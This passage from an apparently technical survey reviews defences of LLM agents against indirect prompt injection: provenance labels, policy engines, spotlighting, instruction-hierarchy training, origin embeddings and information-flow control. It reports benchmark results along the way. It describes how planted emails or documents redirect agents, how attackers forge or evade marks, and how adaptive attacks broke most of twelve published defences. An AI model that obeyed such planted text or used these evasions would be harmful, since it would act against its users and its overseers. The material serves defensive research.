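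Both parts of the rule matter. On Qwen3.6-27B, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time without the check on the source's authority and 28.5% without the check that the evidence supports the fact. Security also depends on which model does the checking. With the same agent, attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time when GPT-4o did the checking and 24.3% when Llama-3.3-70B did. The paper leaves for future work how to make the checker more robust to deliberate deception.

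### Site origins in a browser

Web browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one origin (the combination of protocol, host name and port) from reading data that belongs to another. An agent built into the browser can get around this policy because it remembers what it read on one page and can type it into the next.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such leaks in existing agentic browsers, with and without an attacker. Suppose a page displays part of another site in a frame, and the user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box on that page. The agent may include private data from the framed site, which the outer page can then read.

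Their defence, SOPGuard, labels data with the origin of the page it came from and passes the label on to any text the agent generates from it. When the agent is about to write the text into a page with a different origin, the browser asks the user for permission. In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, SOPGuard reduced violations on the team's benchmark to zero and increased running time by 2% to 6%. It had no statistically significant effect on task completion.

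This rule restricts where data may go, so it protects confidentiality more than it protects the choice of parameters. It also treats a whole site as one party, so a hostile comment could still cause the agent to post the user's private messages publicly on the same site. Copying a flight time from an airline's site into an online calendar makes the system ask the user the same question as a leak does, so the user has to tell the two apart.

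### The same idea against honest mistakes

Agents also choose wrong parameters when nobody is attacking them. She and colleagues designed ProvenanceGuard for this case. It makes three checks before a call that changes something:

- The tool check compares the tool's documentation with the agent's current subtask. It should stop an agent from sending Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him.
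- The parameter check looks for evidence for each value in the user's request or in earlier results. The value can be a calculation, such as $1,700 for two months' rent at $850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as a message body, is exempt.
- The interpretation check looks for other reasonable actions. If the user says only "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so the guard blocks the call and the agent can ask. The model that makes this check doesn't see the proposed call, which might bias it.

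Language models make most of ProvenanceGuard's judgements. One experiment compared the guard with a single prompt that asks the same model whether a tool call is misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models. On Agent-SafetyBench, the single prompt let through 44.3% of misaligned runs, and ProvenanceGuard let through 2.1%. On WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, the single prompt let through 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard let through 18.7%.

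Part of the gain comes from telling the model to look for evidence. A single prompt with that instruction reduced the errors to 14.7% and 20.9%, so the separate checks added little on WorkBench. They helped much more on Agent-SafetyBench, where the researchers had picked cases with missing information, which the interpretation check is meant to catch. Strong models didn't always benefit; GPT-5 missed 2.3% of misaligned WorkBench runs with the simple prompt and 7.4% with ProvenanceGuard.

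ProvenanceGuard intervened in 13.0% of successful WorkBench runs, down from 31.2% with the simple prompt. On Agent-SafetyBench, needless interventions rose from 10.9% to 14.5%, but 34 correct runs were too few to tell whether the increase was real. ProvenanceGuard averaged 3.6 model calls per case and cost about 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the simple prompt.

These results are weak evidence of protection from attackers. The parameter check accepts evidence from any earlier tool result, so an account number planted in an email can count as support. ProvenanceGuard also takes the subtask from the agent's own plan. If the outsider's email in the Project X run had changed the plan to include writing to the contractor, the guard might accept the contractor's address, although a check against the user's request alone would reject it.

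### Matching text or asking a model

Database where-provenance records the cell that a query copied a value from. A text match in an agent's run shows only that the model could have copied the value from the matching text. The systems therefore make different mistakes when a value has no exact match or more than one.

| System | What decides the origin | Paraphrased or computed value | Value that also appears elsewhere |
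|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE | Code, using platform information and exact matches | Blocked if the parameter has a source rule | Allowed if any accepted source contains it |
| AuthGraph | A text search, then a model | The model may accept it | Allowed if the right tool also returned it |
| Agent-Sentry | The agent's declaration, partly checked by code | Often can't be verified, so a model may have to judge | An untrusted copy may make a legitimate value look suspicious |
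| AuthorityFlow | A model that traces facts | Allowed if the model can follow the derivation | Depends on the model finding the real derivation |
| ProvenanceGuard | A model that looks for evidence | Allowed if the model finds support | A planted copy can count as support |

PACT traces each parameter's origin using exact matches, rules of thumb and a model, and treats the parameter as less trusted when its origin is uncertain. In SOPGuard, labels follow the data, so it doesn't need to match values, and rewording a secret shouldn't remove its label.

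Exact matching caused few of ROPE's failures in runs without attacks. Ma and colleagues examined 215 failed tasks from those runs and found that ROPE had denied a call in 96 of them. Strict matching caused the denial in 10 of those, for example when the agent worded an event title differently from the user, and an overly strict rule from the router caused it in another three. In the remaining 83, the legitimate value appeared only in text that an outsider could have written. One user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it, but the supplier's account number was only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment. A better matcher wouldn't help there, because a forged account number would have had the same origin.

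The low count for wording also reflects which parameters ROPE applies its source rules to. Composed text and computed numbers need not appear in any source, so ROPE's guarantee largely excludes them. A model can follow the arithmetic from $850 to $1,700, but an attacker can try to mislead it about which figures to use.

Coincidental matches are a problem because ROPE doesn't track how the agent arrived at a value. Suppose a task allows payments to accounts in the user's records, and a planted email tells the agent to pay the landlord a second time. The landlord's account number is in the records, so the payment passes. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, which stores values found in instructions from outside text. Only the user's request can authorise these values, even if they appear again in a later tool result. SARA would catch the second payment if the request didn't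 name the landlord, but it needs a model to recognise the instruction in the email. Attacks succeeded against SARA at most 0.63% of the time in tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### Attacks that change only the action

An attacker may not need to change any parameter. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the Project X summary to the manager and the meeting time to the contractor. An outsider's email tells the agent to send the summary to the contractor too. Every parameter passes, because the user's request contains the contractor's address and the message body has no restriction. Where-provenance doesn't detect the attack because it tracks where each parameter came from, and the email influenced why the agent made the call. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) treats this kind of influence as a separate class from copied content.

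Fan and colleagues acknowledge this gap by excluding attacks in which the agent calls a dangerous tool with trusted values, and Ma and colleagues note that an injection may influence which accepted value the agent chooses. ROPE's condition also doesn't restrict calls to tools without sensitive parameters. For example, a call to a tool that freezes the user's bank card always meets the condition if the tool takes no arguments.

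ROPE's tests include some attacks of this type. Across both benchmarks and all models, 51 stock attacks succeeded, and 21 of them put harmful content in a message to a permitted recipient. In one, the user asked the agent to send a summary of an article to a colleague, Alice, and the article contained an instruction to send her a link. The agent sent the link as an extra message, and ROPE allowed it because the user had named Alice. Another 23 attacks affected only the agent's reply to the user. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value come from text that the attacker could write.

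The low success rates probably understate the problem. Many of the benchmarks' attacks try to insert a value supplied by the attacker, such as an account number, into a call, and parameter rules are best at stopping this kind of attack. The adaptive attacker in the ROPE tests searched for better wording but kept the same goals. A better test would let the attacker choose goals it can reach using only permitted values.

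Checking the choice of tool as well helps catch unexpected calls. When Wang, Li and Tian removed AuthGraph's check on tool names but kept the parameter check, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 21%. Removing the parameter check instead raised it to 18%. But the name check passes any tool already on the permitted list to the parameter check, so it wouldn't flag the extra message to the contractor.

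FIDES's integrity rule checks the label on the choice of tool, so it would stop the extra message. It would also stop the correct message to the manager unless the planner kept the emails in variables. Much of the appeal of parameter rules is that they let the agent read the emails and still send the summary, but the emails can then influence what the agent does next.

Ma and colleagues argue that the damage is limited because an attacker can only redirect an action to other values from accepted sources. This does limit theft, since the attacker's own account number will usually not be among those values. It offers less protection when the harmful action doesn't require a value supplied by the attacker. If a user asks an agent to read expense claims and approve or reject them, both actions are permitted and the claim number is correct either way. A dishonest employee only needs to write a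 claim that persuades the agent to approve it, and checking where the claim number came from can't show whether the agent should have done so.

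## Experiments that give the labels to the model itself

A policy engine checks an action after the model has chosen it. A developer can instead give the origin label to the model, hoping it will use the outsider's email as information and not follow instructions in it. No outside code enforces the label, so in the Project X run nothing would block the summary, and the protection would depend on how reliably the model heeds the label.

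### Marking untrusted text in the prompt

The simplest method, called spotlighting, changes how the untrusted text looks. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text. Datamarking inserts a mark throughout the text, for example by replacing every space with a caret, so that an email reads "please^forward^this^message". Encoding converts the text to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, which capable models can read. In each version, the system message describes the mark and tells the model not to obey text that carries it.

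Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the current task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack worked more than half the time. A warning in the system message made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably lower performance on four standard language tests. Encoding badly hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance, but not GPT-4's.

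The scoring counted an attack as failed if the model wrote a proper summary, even if it also mentioned the keyword. This makes sense for a summariser, but an attacker who targets an agent is usually happy for it to finish the user's task as long as it also makes one extra call.

The paper also describes how to get around the marks. An attacker who knows the delimiter can type it, and an attack written without spaces escapes a mark that replaces spaces. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend a new random mark for every prompt. If the mark has $k$ characters drawn from a set of $N$, an attacker guesses it with probability $1/N^k$. This only stops forgery, so an attacker can still look for wording that the model obeys even when it is marked.

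Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Google found that inserting a marker into emails every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to act on it. If that is right, the benefit comes more from garbling the attack than from labeling the text's source.

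### Training the model to rank its sources

Chat software already gives every message a role, so a developer can also train the model to respect the roles. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. System messages rank highest, then user messages, then tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore it otherwise.

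"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained a model on instructions that fit together and instructions that conflict. For instructions that fit, it split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, put the pieces in messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer the whole request. For instructions that conflict, it trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked message. It treated every instruction on a web page or in a tool result as one to ignore. That is a safe default, but it would also stop an agent from following a to-do list that the user asked it to work through.

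The training raised robustness by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of it, including injections through tools other than web browsing. General abilities stayed about the same, but the model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message without the training worked much less well. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working. Narisetty and colleagues cite a later test in which ready-made attacks succeeded about 70% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, which has this training.

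Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule more exactly. Let $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ be the set of responses that the higher-ranked messages allow, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set that message $i$ asks for. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Read literally, this doesn't protect the Project X run. The user asks for a summary to go to the manager, and the planted line asks for another email to go to the attacker. An agent can do both, so the sets overlap and the rule lets the planted instruction through. The definition covers conflicts between instructions, but the planted line is a problem because its writer has no authority to give instructions.

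The training generalised beyond the definition. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as never revealing a password, while an attacking model searched for messages that would make GPT-5-Mini fail. On OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections against agents, the share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. Maths and science scores stayed about the same, but a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

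Later work adds more ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels and describes them as a lattice with Biba's "no write up" rule, which here means that a tool result must not override the platform's safety policy. Denning described the same kind of structure, but here the model learns it from examples and no monitor checks that the model follows it.

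This kind of training also makes a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to defer to privileged roles gives more weight to any text labeled with one, so hostile text gains influence if the surrounding software mistakenly gives it a privileged role. Attackers can also imitate the formatting of a privileged message inside a tool result.

### Adding the origin to each token

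Outsiders can imitate the role markers because the markers are tokens in the same stream as the text. Wallace and colleagues suggested moving the signal into the model's internal representation. A model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The word "send" normally gets the same embedding whether the user or an outsider wrote it. If the program changes the embedding according to the source, nothing an outsider types can undo the change.

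*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), or ISE, adds a learned list of numbers for each of four source levels. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues instead rotate each data token's embedding by a fixed 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs. They fine-tuned several open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without attack examples, and compared the rotation with ISE and with a standard model that used delimiters and a prompt explaining them.

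The rotation lowered attack success on all four sets of indirect injections. The average success rate across models fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on the easiest set and from 45% to 36% on one of the hardest. ISE did only slightly better than the delimiters. Usefulness scores barely changed for most models. An origin signal that an attacker can't forge therefore helps by itself, but more than a quarter of attacks still worked on the harder sets. The tests also used only fixed attacks on single replies, without tools.

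### Provenance-aware transformers

In September 2026, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, went a step further and let the label change how the model processes the text. Their program assigns each token to a ring: 0 for the system message, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted outside content. The ring enters the model in two places. First, the model adds an origin embedding to the token's usual one:

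$$x_i = E_{\text{tok}}[t_i] + \alpha \, E_{\text{org}}[r_i]$$

Here $t_i$ is the token, $r_i$ is its ring, and $\alpha$ is a learned number that keeps the signal from fading as it passes through the network.

The second place is attention, the step in which a model decides how much each token should draw on each earlier one. It computes a score for every pair, and Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends only on the two rings:

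$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

The fraction is the usual attention score, based on content. $B$ is a four-by-four table that starts at zero except in two cells, which start at $-\delta$, a large negative number. Those cells apply when the model's own output or the user's text attends to ring 3, the untrusted text. The model exponentiates scores to get weights, so $-\delta$ multiplies the unnormalised weight of untrusted text by $e^{-\delta}$. With $\delta = 5$, for example, the weight would fall to less than 1% of what it was. Training can then adjust the table.

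The first of two training stages uses 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, school maths, exam questions and code to get the model used to the new parts. The second uses 60,200 examples, about 24,000 of which contain a planted instruction that the model must ignore.

Zhang and colleagues compared the result with eleven existing defences and, more usefully, with a model that had the same kind of fine-tuning but no origin components. The table gives attack success rates for some of these on LLaMA-3-8B. The first test set comes from the same source as the training data, and the other three come from elsewhere.

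| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| SecAlign (training only) | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning without origin components | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-aware model | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the improvement on this model. The origin components help on unfamiliar attacks, but the widest gap in the table, in the DataSentinel column, is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages in that column appear to come from a set of only 58 attacks, so 8.6% is five attacks. The benefit is clearer with Mistral-7B, where PI-Attack succeeded 17.8% of the time after fine-tuning alone and almost never with the origin components.

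Zhang and colleagues measured utility by having a judge model compare answers to 805 general requests with those of the original model, so a score of 50% means no change. The provenance-aware version scored 48.8% for LLaMA, 60.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.7% for Mistral. With LLaMA, fine-tuning alone scored 58.1%, but Zhang and colleagues consider the difference within the margin of error.

They also tested attackers with full access to the model's weights, again only on LLaMA. Two published algorithms that search for effective attack strings succeeded about half the time with no defence. Against the provenance-aware model, one succeeded 1.4% of the time and the other 1.6% (the paper's text gives 0.9%). With fine-tuning alone, the rates were 3.2% and 19.7%. This is a better test than using fixed attacks, but both algorithms predate the defence, and no human testers tried to beat it.

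The larger problem is that the training labels are more precise than a mailbox tool's could be. In the training examples, the planted instruction sits inside a permitted document, and the program puts exactly those words in ring 3. A mailbox tool can identify who sent an email but not which sentence in it is an attack, so it would have to put the outsider's whole email in ring 3, where the model suppresses everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate retrieved content is suppressed along with injections. In the Project X run, the summary would omit the outsider's progress report as well as the planted line. The utility tests didn't measure this, because they used general requests and no agent benchmark.

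The labels also don't spread as they do in taint tracking. Everything the model writes goes into ring 1, whatever it had read, so if a hostile sentence gets into a summary, the model later treats that sentence as its own.

Zhang and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on whether models heed labels at all. They set the finished LLaMA model's attention table to zero and left the origin embeddings in place. Attack success rose to between 68% and 90%, far higher than with no defence, so nearly all the protection in this model came from making the untrusted text hard for it to attend to. Removing a part that a model has learned to depend on is a harsh test, though, and a model trained with embeddings alone might do better, as ASIDE's results suggest.

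### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports the attacks on the twelve broken defences that Narisetty and colleagues cite as a warning. People and programs adapted their attacks to each defence, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The main exception was PIGuard, a detector, which failed 71% of the time.

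Two of the twelve, spotlighting and StruQ, clearly gave the model an origin label. StruQ uses special tokens to separate instructions from data and trains the model to respect that separation. MetaSecAlign, a model from the same line of research, also relies on training against injected instructions. The rest used other kinds of prompts or training, detectors, or checks that depend on a secret. The twelve did not include the instruction hierarchy or origin embeddings.

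StruQ failed in every case tested. Attack success against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting with four models on AgentDojo, with and without the marks. The last two columns show the share of legitimate tasks completed.

| Model | Adaptive attack success, no marks | With marks | Tasks completed, no marks | With marks |
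|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 47% | 72% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 57% | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 96% | 99% | 73% | 68% |

The marks also did little to slow the attacker. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 tries without marks and 14 with them.

Human competitors tried one scenario with six model settings, and in four of them a larger share of attempts succeeded when the text was marked. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with marking. This suggests that any protection was too small to detect. It probably doesn't mean that marks make models weaker, since the competitors differed in skill and effort.

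### Fewer incidents, but for whom?

A supporter of these methods can reply that most attackers don't adapt, so a label that lowers the success rate of ordinary attacks and adds little overhead prevents real harm even though an expert can beat it. Narisetty and colleagues partly agree, writing that such defences reduce incidents without bounding them.

The evidence on how marking affects performance mostly supports the reply. Marking did not affect Gemini 2.5 Pro's work, but it reduced the number of tasks Llama-3.3 completed by nearly a third.

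The best evidence on incidents comes from Guo and colleagues, who had 127 paid testers attack GPT-5-Mini before and after the hierarchy training, with a bounty for each success. The share of single attempts that succeeded fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. The share of tasks that a tester eventually broke fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, even though testers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, up from 33. Adding a second model to check the answers lowered that share to 7.1%. The training therefore helped against persistent testers too, but the tests used the same types of task as the training. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to attack the improved one, the attacking model's success rate kept climbing.

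Figures for whole products show that attacks succeed much more often when attackers can retry. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They overstate this a little when they describe it as failure climbing toward certainty. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

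The figures for the newer Fable 5.1 start far lower, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the trained attacker described earlier still broke nearly all the scenarios by way of an older model. Neither product's figures separate the effect of source labels from that of its other training and safeguards.

The reply therefore holds for an attacker who sends one email to a thousand strangers, but it is much weaker for a company with something worth stealing, because its attacker can test attacks on a copy of the same agent.

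### A label the model may ignore

A rule in code produces the same result on every attempt. If FIDES blocks a call because the conversation is untrusted, it will keep blocking that call however many emails the attacker tries. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar systems because, in most of the scenarios they had chosen, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so the attack was bound to fail.

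Zhang and colleagues' attention table falls in between. The program applies it whatever the text says, but its entries are finite, learned numbers, and the rest of the network still determines the output. Setting the two negative entries to minus infinity would turn the table into a real rule, because the model's output could no longer depend on the untrusted text. But this would amount to deleting the text from the prompt, so the model could no longer summarise it. FIDES does roughly the same thing when it puts an email in a variable.

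A policy engine whose rule accepts an untrusted message body will let through a false summary of Project X, but a model that uses labels to treat the emails as data may still decline to write one. This is a reason to give the quarantined model labelled text even when code controls the tool calls. Labels inside the model are less useful for an audit. A policy engine can log the label and the rule behind each refusal, but when a model ignores a planted line, its output doesn't show whether the label was the reason.

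## How far labels spread, and what that costs

A rule in code is only useful while some of the agent's data stays trusted. Sabelfeld and Myers described label creep in ordinary programs. It is worse in agents, because once the model reads any untrusted data, everything it writes afterwards is marked untrusted, and so is anything other agents derive from that output.

### One email at the start of a run

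Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare for Thursday's meeting with a supplier. Everything the agent reads stays in its conversation, and a policy engine blocks any consequential call that carries an untrusted label.

| Step | Information the step needs | Label on the call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the supplier's latest email | User's request | Trusted | Allowed; the conversation becomes untrusted |
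| 2. Look up the meeting time | User's request | Untrusted | Allowed, since it changes nothing |
| 3. Book a room | Calendar | Untrusted | Blocked |
| 4. Tell the team the meeting time | Calendar | Untrusted | Blocked |
| 5. Save notes for the meeting | Email and calendar | Untrusted | Allowed; the file becomes untrusted |
| 6. Next day, a second agent reads the notes | User's new request | Trusted | Allowed; its conversation becomes untrusted |
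| 7. The second agent orders lunch for the team | Staff list | Untrusted | Blocked |

The email may be harmless, and only the notes use it. The booking would have gone through if the agent had made it before opening the email, so whether an action is blocked depends on the order of the steps.

A simple calculation shows how fast this adds up for one agent with one conversation. If a run has $m$ tool calls and $k$ of them, at random positions, bring in untrusted text, the expected share of calls that bring in or carry the label is

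$$\frac{m+1}{m}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$$

In a run of 20 calls, one untrusted read affects 52.5% of the calls on average, and four untrusted reads affect 84%. This is the main reason the policy in the FIDES tests halved the number of tasks the plain GPT-4o agent completed.

### Dividing the work between agents

A developer can slow the spread of labels by giving parts of the work to agents with separate conversations. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how much this helps, without using a language model. Each task is a random graph of 4 to 20 tool calls, in which an arrow means that one call needs another's result. The program distributes the calls among several agents and marks some calls as sensitive. An agent gets the high label when it makes a sensitive call or receives labelled information, even just to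 relay it, and no label is ever lowered.

The measure of lost utility is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{calls that introduce or carry the high label}}{\text{all calls}}$$

Gregory and colleagues compare each layout with an ideal one, in which two agents have a direct link exactly when one needs the other's results.

How far labels spread depends on whether the agents' layout relays messages through a shared agent. In a star, every message passes through a central orchestrator. If agent A sends B a private record, the orchestrator picks up the record's high label and passes it on to D when it later relays a public message from C. In a full mesh, where every pair of agents has a link, C would send that message to D directly, so D would not pick up the label.

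With five agents, 20-call tasks and four sensitive calls, the star layout lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3. The mesh matched the ideal. Denser layouts, meaning those with a larger share of the possible links, tended to lose less, with a rank correlation of -0.96 between density and loss across nine layouts. Nine layouts are a small sample, and the result follows largely from the assumption that agents take on the labels of whatever they relay. An orchestrator that forwarded only a variable's name, as the FIDES planner does, would not need to take on the label of the variable's contents.

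Loss also fell as the number of agents rose from 5 to 20, and when the program concentrated the sensitive calls in a few agents, as a company might with a dedicated banking agent. But somebody has to monitor the links between agents, and a full mesh has 10 links with five agents and 190 with twenty. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise. They calculate that one kind needs 70% fewer links than a mesh on average, but that figure ignores their requirement that the network be connected. The five-agent network of this kind that they tested had 7 links, only 30% fewer than a mesh.

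The share of labelled calls is a rough proxy for lost work. It can overstate the loss: in the supplier run above it gives 100%, because every call either brings in the label or carries it, yet the policy blocked only three of the seven calls. It can also understate the loss, since one blocked call may ruin a whole task. Sensitive calls count as losses, so if half the calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% in any layout. The simulated agents can't look for another way to finish a task, and the random graphs may not resemble office work. Gregory and colleagues leave tests on real workloads for later. But within their model, even the ideal layout has a considerable loss, so a developer who wants to reduce it further has to find a safe way to remove labels.

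### Dropping inputs that made no difference

One way is to remove the labels of inputs that the answer didn't need. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed a method at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge that does this without trusting the model's judgement about which inputs mattered. With two labels, it works as follows:

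1. The model answers using all the documents. This first answer counts as untrusted.
2. The program removes the untrusted documents and calculates how probable the model finds the same answer without them.
3. If the answer is still about as probable, the model writes a new answer from the trusted documents alone. The program discards the first answer and returns the new one, labelled trusted.
4. Otherwise, the program returns the first answer with its untrusted label.

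The test in the second step uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$, all documents $C$ and the reduced set $C'$, the program relaxes the label if

$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C') \leq \lambda$$

where $U$ is the negative of perplexity and $\lambda$ is a tolerance that the developer sets. With more than two labels, the program searches for the least restrictive sets of documents that pass.

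In one test case, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted search result gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives around 8 million. The trusted result is enough to answer the question, so the answer can be trusted. In database provenance, a result with two alternative derivations is as trustworthy as the better one. Joining labels loses this property, and the program recovers some of it by having the model produce the second derivation to check that it exists.

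Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2, a model family from 2023. The untrusted source was unnecessary in 20 of the 40 conversations in their agent test. The smaller model relaxed the label correctly in 17 of those 20 and wrongly in one other conversation. The larger model relaxed it correctly in 19 and wrongly in two. When the researchers instead asked the models directly which sources had mattered, the smaller one found 45% of the possible improvements and the larger one 80%.

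News articles were harder. The smaller model improved the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible, and in 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, the answer had needed an untrusted article. The results also depended heavily on $\lambda$, and the best value differed between datasets.

Missing a real influence can make the final answer worse, but it can't let the untrusted text into that answer, because the model writes it without that text. In the agent test, new answers were about as close to the reference answer as the originals when the untrusted source wasn't needed, but much further from it when the source was needed.

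The guarantee covers the wording of the answer, but the decision to relax the label still depends on the untrusted documents, because they helped shape the first answer. An attacker can therefore block work by planting a line that changes the first answer. The model is unlikely to give that answer without the line, so the label stays untrusted and the policy engine refuses the call. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that if a program's need for a trusted answer is clear in advance, it can leave out the untrusted documents from the start. Their method is most useful when nobody yet knows how the answer will be used, as with an email that someone may later forward.

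Two labels require few extra model calls. If every document has its own unrelated label, the number of extra calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

### Measuring influence inside the model

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence from the model's internal computation. The method takes a stretch of the prompt, such as one sentence, and estimates how much a small change to the numbers representing that sentence would affect the model's next token. A large effect means the sentence has a strong influence.

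Let $U$ be a small random nudge with variance $\tau$ and $Y$ the next token. The quantity of interest is the mutual information $I(U;Y)$, the amount that the token reveals about the nudge. This is too expensive to compute directly, so Štorek and colleagues replace the model with a simpler channel that behaves the same way for small nudges. The information in that channel is

$$\mathrm{GIF} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1 + \tau\lambda_i)$$

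where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of

$$M = J^\top W^\top F\, W J$$

Here $J$ describes how nudges move the model's final internal state, $W$ turns that state into a score for each possible token, and $F$ describes how changes in the scores move the token probabilities. The working system estimates the sum of the eigenvalues, which takes less computation and gives an upper bound on the formula's value.

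In the paper's example, an agent screening job applicants reads a CV containing a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and obeys it. The measured flow into its recommendation is 82 bits from the planted instruction, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the rest. A joined label would mark the recommendation as untrusted whether or not the agent followed the instruction, but these scores distinguish the two cases.

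Štorek and colleagues prove, with a computer-checked proof, that

$$I(U;Y) \leq \mathrm{GIF} + o(\tau)$$

where $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$. The measure therefore never seriously understates the effect of a sufficiently small nudge. But adding an email to a prompt, or removing one, is a large change, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The formula can also give a low score to a text that fully determined the output. When the model is almost certain of its next token, $F$ is close to zero and so is every score, even if one planted sentence is the reason for that certainty. Ranking the parts of a prompt against each other avoids some of this problem. The evaluation does use rankings, though for a different reason: raw scores from different methods aren't on the same scale.

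Štorek and colleagues tested six open models on AgentDojo, a second set of injection attacks and a set of privacy leaks. These benchmarks don't record which words caused an action, so the team checked whether the planted or private words ranked higher in runs where the agent broke the policy than in runs where it didn't. They report this as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen policy-breaking run scores above a randomly chosen compliant one, so guessing gives 0.5. Using only the top-ranked token gave 0.66, and using the top 50 gave 0.87. With the top 50, the score was above 0.9 on both sets of injections but 0.75 on privacy leaks. The attention scores that one version of RTBAS relies on did worse throughout.

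DAPLab's project page, *Information Flow Control* (2026), describes the method's recall as near-perfect. The AUROC figures are more modest, especially for privacy, and a policy engine that removed labels based on these scores would sometimes miss a real influence. The untrusted text would then still affect an output that the program treats as trusted, which doesn't happen in Siddiqui and colleagues' method. A developer could reduce this risk by using the scores only to choose what text to leave out, then having the model answer again without it.

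Štorek and colleagues use the scores to reduce the evidence shown to another language model, which then allows or denies the call. On the two injection benchmarks, a model with 8 billion parameters that saw only the three most influential passages did about as well as GPT-5.5 reading entire runs, at less than one-eightieth of the cost. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could compute the scores for agents up to 200 times its size with almost no loss of accuracy, so the method may work for agents whose internals are private. A language model still makes the final decision, so the method has the weaknesses of a model's judgement.

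### Labels that pass between agents

Stopping labels at the boundary between agents would limit the spread, but it would also hide what the agents do together. One agent may retrieve a password, a second reword the message that contains it, and a third email the result, and each step can look harmless alone. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries labels through all the steps and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path.

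SafeFlow's seven labels describe risks more than origins. They include reading sensitive data, accessing credentials and sending something outside. A language model assigns some labels by reading the request, and code adds others when an agent uses certain kinds of tools. Fixed rules then block risky actions. For example, they stop sensitive data from reaching an outside recipient unless the task requires it and the recipient is authorised.

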